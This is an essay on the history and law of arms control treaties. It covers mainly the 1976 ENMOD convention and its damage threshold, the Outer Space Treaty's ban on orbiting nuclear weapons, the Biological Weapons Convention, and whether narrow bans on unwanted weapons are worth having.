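Mexico, Argentina, Panama and Peru first asked the Assembly to send the draft back to Geneva for another year of negotiation. On 2 December they proposed instead that governments send in their views by 30 June 1977, because members had not had time to give the text "the consideration it deserves". Finland introduced the rival resolution, which approved the convention and opened it for signature.

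Nigeria persuaded the sponsors of Finland's draft resolution to change one word. The draft said that the Assembly "commends" the convention, but the final version only "refers" it to all states "for their consideration, signature and ratification". A government with doubts could vote for this without praising the treaty.

India then moved that the First Committee vote on Finland's draft before Mexico's, and Nigeria seconded. The UN General Assembly report gives the results of the three votes on 3 December, and Vöneky gives the result of the Assembly's vote a week later.

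| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee: consider Finland's draft first | 59 | 31 | 30 |
| First Committee: adopt Finland's draft | 89 | 11 | 25 |
| First Committee: take no action on Mexico's draft | 49 | 42 | 35 |
| General Assembly, 10 December: approve the convention | 96 | 8 | 30 |

The third vote was much closer than the others. Only seven votes kept Mexico's draft from coming to a vote, although the committee had just adopted the rival text by a large majority. Some of the 42 may have thought only that Mexico deserved a vote, so the number doesn't measure support for its position. Still, it suggests that more governments were uneasy about the treaty, or about the hurry, than the eleven that voted against adopting it.

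Those eleven were Burundi, Ecuador, Grenada, Kenya, Kuwait, Mauritius, Mexico, Panama, Peru, Trinidad and Tobago, and Zambia. The First Committee's report lists the votes but not the reasons for them. Mexico had explained its position at length. Most of the others had no seat in Geneva, so they may have agreed with Mexico about the threshold or only about the lack of time to study the text.

The motives of some abstaining states are easier to infer. Argentina had told the Geneva committee that it could not accept the text because of its threshold and definitions. Egypt had wanted to remove the threshold, ban threats and protect every state. Pakistan's delegation had doubts about the threshold and the experts' committee, and had been waiting for firm instructions from its government.

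Sweden, Yugoslavia and Romania all voted for the convention despite their criticisms. Romania had voted with Mexico on both procedural motions, so it probably voted for the convention because it preferred a weak treaty to none.

By 10 December, the opponents no longer included Burundi, Mauritius, Peru, or Trinidad and Tobago, but they had gained Albania. The superpowers still faced more opposition than they had over the Seabed Treaty, which drew only two votes against, neither from Mexico.

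Some of the doubters later joined ENMOD. Vöneky lists Egypt and Brazil among its parties. Iran signed but has not ratified it. France, which abstained in the First Committee, did not join. Governments tried again to clarify or remove the threshold at the 1984 and 1992 review conferences but could not reach a consensus on removing it, according to a summary of the convention by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

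## Does a ban on severe environmental warfare permit the rest?

In 1976 García Robles warned that ENMOD would entitle governments to use environmental techniques below its threshold. But international law generally leaves states free to do what no rule forbids. The Permanent Court of International Justice gave the best-known statement of this principle in the 1927 Lotus case, when it held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. By that reasoning, a government was already free to seed clouds over one small valley before ENMOD, and the treaty didn't change that.

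García Robles went further and claimed that forbidding severe effects creates a right to cause lesser ones. That doesn't follow if other rules forbid the lesser ones.

### The other rules

Armies also have to obey the general law of war. A May 2026 fact sheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use*, names two general principles that protect the environment without mentioning it. Distinction limits attacks to military objectives, and proportionality forbids methods that cause excessive damage. Jarose adds a 1907 limit on destroying enemy property and the Martens clause, which keeps people under the protection of custom and humanity in cases that no treaty covers. The clause comes close to directly answering the argument that a treaty permits whatever it does not ban, though it is too vague to decide many cases.

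These rules have gaps of their own. Proportionality allows an army to ruin a river or a forest if it expects enough military advantage. Governments also disagree about whether a forest is a civilian object. In comments to the UN's International Law Commission in 2022, Israel said that part of the natural environment is a civilian object only when civilians use it or rely on it for their health or survival. The United States said that the environment is not always a civilian object.

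In the earlier example of rain over a single valley, country A wanted to stop country B's supply trucks. If the trucks are military, they are a lawful target, and if the mud does little harm to civilians, the attack is probably proportionate. The general law of war therefore does little to restrict the technique that the Pentagon most wanted to keep. It would do much more to restrict a flood that drowned villagers, but ENMOD already prohibits such a flood because its effects are severe.

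García Robles therefore overstated the legal point. ENMOD preserved an existing freedom to make small amounts of rain rather than creating a right to do so. Mexico wanted to abolish that freedom, and the other rules mostly don't restrict it either.

### One test or all three

How much the gap matters depends on how high the threshold is. In 1977 a separate group of diplomats in Geneva finished Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which governs wars between states. It bans methods of warfare that cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment, whereas ENMOD uses "or", so meeting one criterion is enough.

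An attack can meet or fail each of three tests, so there are eight possible combinations. ENMOD joins the tests with "or", so it covers the seven combinations in which an attack meets at least one. The Protocol joins them with "and", so it covers only the combination in which an attack meets all three. The Protocol's negotiators also gave the terms more demanding meanings.

| | ENMOD | Additional Protocol I |
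|---|---|---|
| Tests the effects must meet | Any one | All three |
| Duration | Months, or about a season | A decade or more |
| Area | Several hundred square kilometres | No agreed figure |
| Conduct covered | Deliberate changes to the environment | Any method of warfare, including its side effects |
| Harm that counts | Actual harm, as Jarose reads it | Intended or expected harm |
| Protection | Other parties to the treaty | The natural environment |

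Suppose an army destroys 400 square kilometres of forest and the trees take eight years to recover. The damage exceeds ENMOD's threshold by area and again by duration. It doesn't reach the Protocol's, however severe it is, because eight years is less than a decade. (Whether destroying a forest is "environmental modification" in the first place is a separate dispute.)

Koppe explains in *Use of nuclear weapons and protection of the environment* that the Protocol's negotiators did not want to outlaw ordinary battlefield damage. Britain worried that a tank commander who flattened a clump of trees could become a war criminal. Some delegates thought "long-term" meant at least twenty or thirty years, and others thought the ban would not cover the devastation of France in the First World War. ENMOD doesn't apply to damage that armies cause incidentally, so its drafters could set a lower threshold.

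The similar wording confused even people who followed the subject. In *How Much is Too Much?*, Paul (1992) reported on a Canadian government workshop held to prepare for an ENMOD conference. He wrote that "long-lasting" generally meant about a decade and "widespread" at least 700 square kilometres. The decade probably came from the Protocol. Anyone who believed these figures would have thought ENMOD allowed far more than it does.

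### Where the three words went next

Mexico had also predicted that the threshold clause would set a precedent. Lawyers did keep using its words, but mostly in the Protocol's stricter form. Rigo García (2025), in *Ecocide*, traces them to the legal scholar Richard Falk, who wrote of "widespread and long-term damage" in a draft convention on ecocide in 1973. The Yale plant biologist Arthur Galston had coined "ecocide" three years earlier to describe what American herbicides were doing to Vietnam. By 1975 versions of Falk's phrase were in drafts of both ENMOD and the Protocol, so ENMOD is only partly responsible for the later use of the words.

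In 1991 the International Law Commission drafted a provision making it a crime to wilfully cause "widespread, long-term and severe" environmental damage, in peace or war. Poland, Britain and the United States were concerned that these words had no clear meaning. The commission's final text, in 1996, made such damage a crime only in war.

Two years later, governments negotiated the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. They considered three versions of an environmental war crime. The first would have punished such damage in every case, the second only if military necessity didn't justify it, and the third only if it was excessive compared with the expected military advantage. They chose the third, which protected the environment least. Rigo García attributes the choice mainly to American influence.

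The court can convict under the final text only if it finds that the attacker knew the damage would meet all three tests and be "clearly excessive". According to Rigo García, nobody has been prosecuted under it. The ICRC notes that the court's prosecutors published a policy in 2025 on also using other parts of the Statute against environmental crimes. The Statute covers only individual guilt, so conduct that is not a crime under it may still break a state's obligations.

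Recent proposals for a separate crime of ecocide use the same vocabulary. In 2021 a group convened by the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed a definition that required damage to be widespread, long-term and severe. The same year, an expert panel convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation required severe damage that was also either widespread or long-term. Each of the three criteria can be met or not, which gives eight possible combinations. The UCLA group's definition covers one of them, the panel's covers three, and ENMOD's "or" covers seven. In 2024 Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide to the Rome Statute.

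Rigo García doubts that the words suit peacetime unless their definitions change, because diplomats chose them to describe damage they thought only certain weapons and tactics could cause. Mexico's worry about precedent looks justified on this point, because lawyers have spent decades adapting a phrase from the 1970s instead of asking from scratch how much damage should be a crime.

### The review conferences and the Gulf oil fires

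ENMOD's parties have held two conferences to review it. At the first, in Geneva in September 1984, 34 of the 43 parties attended and declared that all parties had "faithfully observed" the treaty. Compliance was easy, since hardly anyone could have used most of the techniques on the list. Britain thought ENMOD was aimed at new techniques, while Czechoslovakia thought it covered existing ones too, and the conference left the question open.

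Sweden objected that the definition of "widespread" might leave a country smaller than several hundred square kilometres without legal protection, because an attack could ruin all of its territory and still not count as widespread. Sweden was right about that word, but such a country could still complain of effects that were long-lasting or severe.

In 1991 Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwait's oil wells and polluted the waters of the Gulf. Argentina called this "a clear-cut example" of what ENMOD prohibits, and at least three other governments took a similar view. But the treaty didn't bind Iraq, which had signed but not ratified it.

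Even if Iraq had been a party, there would have been an argument about whether the fires counted, for reasons unrelated to the threshold. Paul reported that experts at the Canadian workshop said it was hard to prove that Iraq had meant to damage the environment, because it might instead have wanted to hinder or impoverish the victors. In a 1992 law journal article that Jarose discusses, Laura Edgerton argued that Iraq had not manipulated natural processes because it was not trying to change the climate.

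Koppe notes that the UN Security Council held Iraq responsible for all the environmental damage resulting from its illegal use of force against Kuwait. The Council did not treat a gap in ENMOD as permission, which is a good practical answer to the argument from silence. But the Council was responding to an invasion, and a country that used a small environmental technique in an otherwise lawful war would not face the same claim.

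The second conference, in September 1992, had the fires to discuss. Canada planned to propose lower thresholds and a way for the UN Secretary-General to investigate suspected violations. The 32 parties attending did not lower the threshold, but they agreed that ENMOD prohibits hostile use of herbicides if it upsets the ecological balance of a region and so has widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. They relied on the American statement of April 1976, which a Dutch diplomat had raised again in March 1992. The General Assembly endorsed the conclusion in December, after a draft resolution had noted with satisfaction that the parties were meeting their obligations under Article I (United Nations, 1992).

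American forces sprayed about 14,000 square kilometres of South Vietnam between 1961 and 1971, according to Rigo García. That is more than forty times the 300 square kilometres that might just count as "widespread". The law-of-war manuals of Australia, Germany and the United States now treat widespread use of defoliants as a violation of ENMOD. The treaty seems to have made herbicidal warfare, at least, less respectable. The United States lost little by agreeing, because it had stopped spraying two decades earlier.

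### Is ENMOD a "toothless tiger"?

Many legal scholars have thought ENMOD bans almost nothing an army could actually do. Jozef Goldblat, a Polish diplomat and arms control writer, criticised it in 1977 and 1982. In the passages Jarose quotes, he doubted that anyone would cause the listed phenomena for "rational warlike purposes", since the effects would not fall only or mainly on the enemy. He also objected that techniques with more limited effects had "escaped proscription", and he wanted them all banned. In 2019 Emily Crawford called ENMOD a "toothless tiger" with aims better suited to science fiction.

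The sceptics usually read the treaty as covering only attacks in which natural forces cause the damage, such as setting off an earthquake or steering a storm. On this reading, bombing a dam or burning a forest would fall outside it, even if the damage were as great.

Jarose argues that ENMOD covers any method of deliberately changing the environment for a hostile purpose, however simple the technology. Article II refers to "any technique" and sets no minimum level of sophistication. The exotic list in the Understanding on Article II, which the sceptics rely on heavily, contains only outcomes that would always break the treaty, so it is a poor guide to where the ban ends.

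She also found support in the negotiating record. In December 1976 the Dutch delegate, van der Zee, told the First Committee that he had looked for hostile activities the treaty would still allow. He could think only of making or clearing fog, diverting a creek near a border, and "other such small activities". He did not mention rainmaking, presumably because he thought the treaty always prohibited hostile changes to anything on the list, which included precipitation. His speech supports country B in the valley example, but it is one delegate's view, and he was defending a text his government had decided to accept.

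Jarose also shows that some of the sceptics were repeating one another. Falk wrote in 1989 that ENMOD seemed to forbid only techniques "beyond the scope of rational war-making", citing only Goldblat. Mark Caggiano cited Falk in 1993, and Andy Rich cited Caggiano in 2004. The apparent consensus among these four authors therefore comes from Goldblat. This is a fair criticism of the scholarship, but it doesn't show that Goldblat was wrong.

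He was right about a lot, and he wrote long before anyone published the papers in which Kissinger told President Ford that the ban would cover techniques of limited military value. Jarose's argument does not refute his complaint about smaller techniques, because she agrees that an operation must exceed the threshold to break the treaty.

Her reading has other difficulties. The Soviet draft of 1974 had listed burning vegetation and flooding land, and the identical drafts of 1975 left both out. When other delegates asked for more realistic examples, the sponsors refused. The American delegate explained that the list was only for unambiguous cases, but burning down a large forest seems at least as unambiguous as changing an ocean current. The preamble also mentions the danger of "new means of warfare".

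Jarose's case is strongest on herbicides. Spraying a jungle manipulates only the natural processes that keep the plants alive, and sets off no storm or earthquake. If that counts as environmental modification, it is hard to see why burning the same jungle would not. Canada's ambassador, Peggy Mason, made a similar point in 1992, when some governments wanted to describe ENMOD as a treaty about future technology but still have it cover herbicides. Jarose's shorter article, the Lieber Institute's *ENMOD* (2025), extends the reasoning to fires, avalanches and poisoned water.

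Koppe reads the 1992 conclusion more narrowly. Because it refers to herbicides used "as an environmental modification technique", he thinks it does not extend the treaty beyond its original text. The conference could not agree about other simple methods, and 23 of the 55 parties were absent. Jarose replies that the absent governments had plenty of notice and never objected. That is a reasonable basis for treating the conclusion on herbicides as binding, but it does not resolve the disagreement about other methods among the governments that attended.

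Her reading fits some recent events better than others. In 2023 the destruction of the Kakhovka Dam in Ukraine flooded an area she puts at 7,300 square kilometres. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to ENMOD, so she thinks Russia probably broke the treaty if it breached the dam deliberately to cause the flood. She also suggests that China may have violated ENMOD by building military islands on coral reefs in the South China Sea, because of the harm to Vietnam's fisheries. This seems less convincing, because Article I covers techniques used "as the means of" damage to another party, and the loss of fish looks like a side effect of construction.

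Jarose is probably right that simple methods can violate the treaty, and Goldblat was right that small operations can fall outside it. The disagreement is mostly about which techniques count, whereas Mexico objected to how large their effects had to be for the ban to apply.

### Has the threshold served as an excuse?

The claim that ENMOD permits lesser environmental warfare would be much stronger if a government had defended an operation by arguing that its effects were too small, too brief or too mild for the treaty to apply. Governments have seldom needed this defence, because others have rarely accused them of violating the treaty. In 2024, Jarose still described a first formal complaint as a possibility.

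Governments argued about the treaty's reach at the International Court of Justice, which gave an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons in 1996. Egypt and Iran claimed that using such weapons would violate ENMOD, and the United States and Britain disagreed. The United States and Britain probably did not rely on the threshold, since a nuclear explosion could easily exceed it. Koppe offers a better argument for their side. He says ENMOD bans the technique and not the weapon, so a nuclear explosion would violate it only if someone used one to manipulate a natural process, for example to cause a tsunami. The court did not discuss this point.

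The permission claim could be true even if no government ever cited the threshold in public. A military lawyer could approve a small cloud-seeding operation because it fell below the threshold, and outsiders might never hear of it. To establish the claim, a historian would need something like a legal opinion or an order that cited the threshold as a reason to go ahead.

Armies may also have avoided small-scale rainmaking because its results in Southeast Asia were doubtful. If so, the exemption the Pentagon wanted did little harm.

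### The treaty in 2026

ENMOD had 78 parties in January 2024, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and India. They held their second and most recent review conference in 1992. In 2013 the UN asked them whether they wanted a third, but fewer than the required ten governments said yes. A majority of the parties could still request one.

The International Committee of the Red Cross now describes ENMOD a little more broadly. Jarose quotes its 2003 fact sheet as saying that the ban concerned phenomena "such as hurricanes, tidal waves or changes in climate". The May 2026 version adds changes in weather patterns and upsets to a region's ecological balance, and it reports the 1992 conclusion on herbicides. It does not say that ENMOD covers every simple method of destruction.

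The ICRC advises governments to criminalize the prohibited techniques, including their use abroad by people under the government's jurisdiction, and to teach the rules to their armed forces. It updated its guidelines on protecting the environment in war in 2020, and in May 2026 it listed as forthcoming a further guide with examples of national laws. Its stated priority is to get more countries to join and implement the existing treaties, which would leave ENMOD's threshold unchanged.

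## What can be said for banning weapons nobody wants?

The Red Cross would rather bring more governments into ENMOD than reopen its terms. That makes sense only if a treaty with modest terms is worth having. Defenders of such treaties have usually argued that a weapon is easiest to ban before anyone has built it, and that a stricter text would drive away the governments whose signatures matter most.

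### Before the weapon has supporters

In March 1969 President Nixon asked his delegation in Geneva to pursue a seabed agreement. He wrote that, like the treaties on Antarctica and outer space, it would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start", as quoted in the Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)*.

The argument concerns domestic politics as much as the behaviour of rivals. Once a weapon exists, with a budget and a place in war plans, its contractors and the officers who have trained with it will object to giving it up. Before then, opponents of a ban can defend only the option of building it, as the Joint Chiefs found when a ban on seabed weapons was proposed.

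A ban on a weapon nobody wants is a kind of insurance. It is useful only if some government later wants the weapon and the treaty then makes that government hesitate or helps others respond. The best tests are therefore cases in which a weapon became more attractive after states had renounced it. The reported Russian missile on the seabed may be one, but the public evidence for it is thin. There is much more evidence from outer space.

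### What Article IV left free

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty commits its parties "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction. It also bars them from installing such weapons on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or stationing them in space in any other way. The two superpowers had announced much the same restraint in a nonbinding General Assembly resolution in 1963. According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, the Soviet Union agreed to it only on condition that nobody would inspect its payloads before launch.

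Most military uses of space stayed legal:

| Military use of space | Does Article IV forbid it? |
|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon on an orbiting satellite | Yes |
| A nuclear missile that passes through space on its way to a target | No |
| A nuclear missile that enters orbit but comes down before completing a circuit | No, on the American interpretation of 1967 |
| Satellites for spying, communications or targeting | No |
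| A conventional weapon in orbit | No |
| An orbiting missile interceptor without a nuclear warhead | No |

The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes that some analysts read the treaty as banning all types of weapons because it refers repeatedly to peaceful purposes. Governments' conduct since 1967 gives that reading little support.

This ban affected a project the Joint Chiefs wanted to protect. It looks even emptier at first than the seabed ban, because both governments had publicly renounced the weapon more than three years before they signed. But the Chiefs had sought a loophole in the 1963 statement for a nuclear-armed anti-missile system in orbit, and the treaty closed it by explicitly mentioning nuclear weapons. In June 1967, a few months after the signing, the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon was planning such a system. The State Department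 concluded internally that the system would violate the treaty, and added that nobody could tell a defensive warhead in orbit from an offensive one.

The treaty had a modest early success when it gave one part of the government a legal objection to another's project. It isn't clear how much the objection mattered, because the Pentagon was about to announce a ground-based system and might have dropped the orbital one anyway.

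The treaty gives no one the right to inspect satellites. Neither superpower proposed such a right, and Washington told its negotiators to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement. The obvious explanation is that the United States wanted to protect its spy satellites. If so, the omission was a deliberate exemption. The Americans did push for open access to every installation on the Moon, where neither country yet had anything to hide, but eventually settled for visits by arrangement.

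The Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty but warned in 1966 that the United States could not verify whether a satellite carried a nuclear weapon. Johnson administration officials conceded that a few bombs might go undetected but thought a few would not matter, because bombing the earth from orbit would take many weapons and a support network too big to hide.

### A missile that stopped short of one orbit

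On 3 November 1967, less than a month after the treaty entered into force, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union had tested a missile that seemed to do what Article IV prohibits. American officials called it a fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS. It would carry a warhead of two to three megatons into an orbit only about 100 miles up, whereas an ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles. A retrorocket would then bring the warhead down before it completed an orbit. The Soviet weapon could approach the United States from the south, which American early-warning radars did not cover.

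McNamara said the tests were legal. The missiles had carried no warhead and had not completed an orbit, and the treaty did not ban developing weapons.

Edward Welsh, who ran the staff of the government's space council, objected the next day. He told the White House, correctly as a matter of physics, that an object is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to circle the Earth, even if it is brought down early. State Department officials also argued in private that nothing in the treaty required a full orbit, but the administration overruled them. The department later went further than McNamara's announcement, saying that even a live warhead on such a flight would not break the treaty, because a "true" orbital system would keep its weapons in space more permanently.

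Spurgeon Keeny, then a White House adviser, agreed with McNamara about what the drafters had intended but thought his explanation unwise. The Soviet missile was clearly capable of several orbits. By stressing the single orbit, McNamara had implied that a longer flight would violate the treaty, even with nothing on board. Keeny recommended playing the point down "until we know where we are going".

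McNamara's interpretation suited the United States too. In September he had announced Sentinel, an anti-missile system whose Spartan interceptor would explode a nuclear warhead about 350 miles up. The air force also had a nuclear-armed Thor rocket for destroying satellites. The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* points out that his reasoning allowed all of these weapons, because each would carry a warhead into space only in wartime. The essay regards this as the treaty's true meaning. *Bombs in orbit?* gives more weight to diplomacy, since Johnson needed Soviet help to finish the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two explanations are compatible, and under either one the United States did not have to give up a weapon.

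The episode is better evidence for the permission claim than anything in ENMOD's history. An American defence secretary publicly said that a nuclear weapon system was lawful because a treaty did not cover it, and the Soviet Union deployed 18 launchers from 1968. This does not prove the claim, because Soviet engineers had started work on the system in 1962, five years before the treaty.

The two superpowers later extended the agreement, which The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, had called "already crumbling" in 1968, although neither had technically violated it. SALT II would have banned fractional-orbit missiles in the same article as seabed launchers, and START did ban them in 1991. But START expired in 2009 and never applied to China, which, according to American officials, has since tested a similar system.

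### When somebody wants the banned weapon

The essay on FOBS concluded that Article IV prohibits an "undesirable, expensive, and impractical" way of basing nuclear weapons. This is close to the empty-ban claim, though the writer approves of the narrow interpretation. The essay also considered it improbable that such a weapon would be deployed, but in February 2024 the United States made public an intelligence finding that Russia was developing one.

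The reported weapon has a different purpose from the one diplomats worried about in 1967. A bomb on a satellite is still an awkward way to attack a city, but it could do enormous damage to other satellites. A nuclear explosion in space would endanger more than 9,500 of them, according to Kuramitsu's *Russia Vetoes UN Resolution on Outer Space Treaty* (2024). Because one bomb might do that much damage, the Johnson administration's reason for tolerating a few undetected weapons no longer holds. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) traces Moscow's interest in anti-satellite weapons to Soviet war planning, which treated destroying American satellites as part of a nuclear war.

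On 24 April 2024, Japan and the United States put a draft resolution to the UN Security Council that affirmed the duty to comply with Article IV. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt First-Ever Resolution on Arms Race*, it also called for further measures against an arms race in space, including binding and verifiable ones. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it.

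Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, defended the veto by making the same complaint that nonaligned delegates had once made about Soviet and American drafts. He accused the sponsors of trying to "camouflage their lack of interest" in keeping all weapons out of space. Russia and China had proposed an amendment calling for that, but it failed with seven votes for and seven against. This was a weak reason for a veto, because a government that wants all weapons out of space loses nothing by reaffirming a ban on the worst of them.

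UN News' *Second draft resolution on weapons-free outer space fails in Security Council* reported that a Russian draft resolution against all weapons in space failed by the same count in May. Algeria, Ecuador, Guyana, Mozambique and Sierra Leone voted for it. They must also have voted for the American and Japanese text in April, since only Russia and China withheld their support. Sweden had likewise supported the narrow seabed ban while asking for a wider one.

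The accusation against Russia became more specific in November 2026, when German news organisations reported that Western intelligence services thought Russia might launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S before the end of the year. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026), the German investigation suggested that Russia had already built the satellite and kept it in storage near Moscow for several years. David's *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (2026) describes a new report in which the US Defense Intelligence Agency also says that Russia is developing such a satellite.

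Russia's Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called the accusation absurd and said that Russia was complying with the Outer Space Treaty. She added that the treaty has no mechanism for checking compliance, according to Fakti.bg's *Zakharova denies*. The intelligence behind the accusation remains secret, so outsiders cannot check it either.

If the reports are accurate, Article IV did not stop Russia from building the weapon, and on McNamara's interpretation it did not even forbid building it. But Russia can't easily threaten anyone with a satellite it says does not exist. The treaty also let Germany's Foreign Ministry call the deployment of nuclear weapons in space a serious violation rather than just an unwelcome development. These are advantages for Russia's opponents, though they would be little comfort if Russia put the satellite in orbit.

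The United States has been much more open about weapons that the treaty allows. On 14 September 2026 Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told a military conference that the country now had "on-orbit space control weapons", but declined to explain what they could do. No American official had said this publicly before, according to Marcia Smith's *Meink* (2026), an article for SpacePolicyOnline. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, suggested he might mean jammers. She worried that Russia and China would use the announcement to justify their own programmes.

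Orbiting missile interceptors are a larger gap. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned them, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty does not cover interceptors without nuclear warheads. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a new missile shield, now called Golden Dome, and in April 2026 the Space Force announced contracts with twelve companies for prototype interceptors. The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*, a Russian-language summary of Bloomberg's reporting, gives a prototype budget of $3.2 billion and an official estimate that a full network could cost more than $700 billion. No country has deployed such a system, but *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* (Jamison, 2026) reported that flight demonstrations would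 begin in 2027.

These interceptors now have contractors, a budget and a general in charge of them, so a government that proposed banning them would meet the resistance that Nixon's argument predicts.

### A ban on something one drafter wanted

The Biological Weapons Convention began as a British draft in 1969, but the final treaty was based on identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted in August 1971. It opened for signature the following April. Unlike the seabed and space treaties, it required states to give up any weapons they already had. It is a good test of the assumption that two superpowers will jointly ban only what neither wants.

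The assumption holds fairly well on the American side. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons in the spring of 1969. The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a set of document summaries, shows that he urged his staff that summer to stop using a single term for both, because they were separate programmes. Separating them probably made it easier to give up one and keep the other. On 25 November Nixon restricted biological research to defensive work and endorsed the aims of the British draft.

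By 1971, American diplomats were offering to ban weapons that their president had already renounced. The draft treaty left out chemical weapons, which the United States still kept and the Soviet Union had wanted to ban at the same time. A treaty banning chemical weapons did not open for signature until 1993.

The Soviet Union ratified the convention and was one of the three governments chosen to keep its official texts. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union greatly expanded a secret programme to develop biological weapons. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the offensive programme had existed.

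So the Soviet Union, one of the convention's two drafters, very much wanted the weapons it had renounced. This also weakens the otherwise plausible inference that hostile powers will forgo inspections only if neither is tempted to cheat. Soviet officials may have found the convention acceptable because it had no inspections.

This counterexample is uncomfortable for defenders of joint drafting. It shows that a superpower draft can ban a weapon one side wanted, but only because the Soviet Union broke the treaty on an enormous scale. Had it complied, a critic could still have supposed that neither side had ever wanted the weapon.

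The convention only partly supports Nixon's argument about timing. The Soviet programme had scientists, generals and factories behind it, and it continued for years after the treaty banned it. But the American programme had supporters too, and Nixon ended it within months of ordering a study.

### What a stricter text costs

Defenders of modest treaties also say that the superpowers would have rejected more demanding ones. Two treaties that other governments drafted help to test this claim.

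The nuclear powers eventually backed García Robles's Treaty of Tlatelolco. Britain ratified its protocol against using nuclear weapons in the zone in 1969, the United States in 1971, France and China in 1974, and the Soviet Union in 1979. Several attached statements reserving some freedom to respond if a treaty member attacked them with the help of a nuclear ally.

The protocol required little of these countries, since they had no evident plans to use nuclear weapons in Latin America and did not have to give up any warheads. Argentina and Brazil had more to lose because they had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes, and they did not become full parties until 1994. The treaty let each government bring it into force for itself by waiving certain conditions, so willing governments did not have to wait.

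The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons would require any nuclear power that joined to give up its nuclear weapons entirely. According to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, its parties promise not to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to let anyone station them on their territory. As early as 1966, Myrdal compared the proposed ban on new nuclear powers to an eleventh commandment that was "valid for some", according to a Wilson Center article. The article argues that the nuclear powers' failure to disarm prepared the way for the 2017 treaty.

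*First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (UA.News, 2026) reported that the nuclear weapons ban treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories when the conference opened on 30 November 2026. None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has joined. The treaty's newness doesn't explain this, because four of the five nuclear powers at the time ratified the Tlatelolco protocol within nine years of that treaty's opening for signature.

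Supporters of the 2017 treaty reply that they did not expect nuclear powers to sign early and hope to make the weapons disreputable first. There is little sign of this yet. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without an agreed replacement.

In a third case, a ban failed after critics held out for more. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union brought the Geneva committee a joint proposal to ban radiological weapons, which would scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Neither country was known to want them. Sweden tried to add a ban on attacking nuclear power stations, which it thought would do more good because such an attack could cause the same contamination. The committee discussed both proposals for about a decade and finished neither. If nobody wanted radiological weapons, the loss was small, though a treaty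 might have been useful against a later government that did.

Comparing Tlatelolco with the 2017 treaty supports the argument that nuclear powers stay out of treaties that demand a lot of them. It does less to justify the particular limits of the Seabed Treaty and ENMOD. Other governments won amendments to both and the superpowers still joined, so the original drafts were not the strictest that the two would accept. In both cases the Soviet Union had also proposed a much wider ban, which the United States refused. Kissinger thought the two versions of the environmental ban hardly differed in practice, so Washington might have accepted the stricter one if its diplomats had faced more pressure.

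### Was a test ban within reach?

Someone could accept both defences and still object that the small treaties used up time and pressure that should have gone into a test ban or a production cut-off. That objection is convincing only if the superpowers might have agreed to one of these larger measures.

Moscow consistently opposed a cut-off, and more discussion in Geneva would probably not have brought the two sides close to one. In 1995 the committee's successor, the Conference on Disarmament, agreed to negotiate a cut-off treaty, but more than thirty years later it still has not produced one.

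A comprehensive test ban also looked unlikely in 1969, when Washington had new warheads to test and the two sides disagreed about inspection. In July 1974, on the day they issued their statement on environmental warfare, the superpowers signed a treaty on underground tests. It limited each explosion to 150 kilotons, fifteen times the ceiling Khatri had suggested in 1969, and most of the tests either side wanted to conduct were well below that limit. As with environmental warfare, they could agree to ban only what exceeded a threshold.

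In 1977, soon after ENMOD opened for signature, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating the complete ban on nuclear tests that President Carter wanted. The Soviets dropped their demand that France and China join at the start, agreed to suspend nuclear explosions for civil engineering, and accepted in principle that foreigners could inspect suspicious events by invitation. Some of the obstacles that Roshchin had presented as fixed in 1976 were evidently negotiable a year later.

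This helps the critics, because it suggests a test ban was less hopeless in the mid-1970s than the official positions implied. But the talks progressed because Carter, the new president, wanted them to, and the three governments held them in private, outside the committee that had spent the summer of 1976 on ENMOD. They failed because the Joint Chiefs and the weapons laboratories opposed a permanent ban, Carter gave priority to SALT II, and relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. None of these reasons had anything to do with small treaties, and if any treaty displaced the test ban in those years, it was SALT II, a large one.

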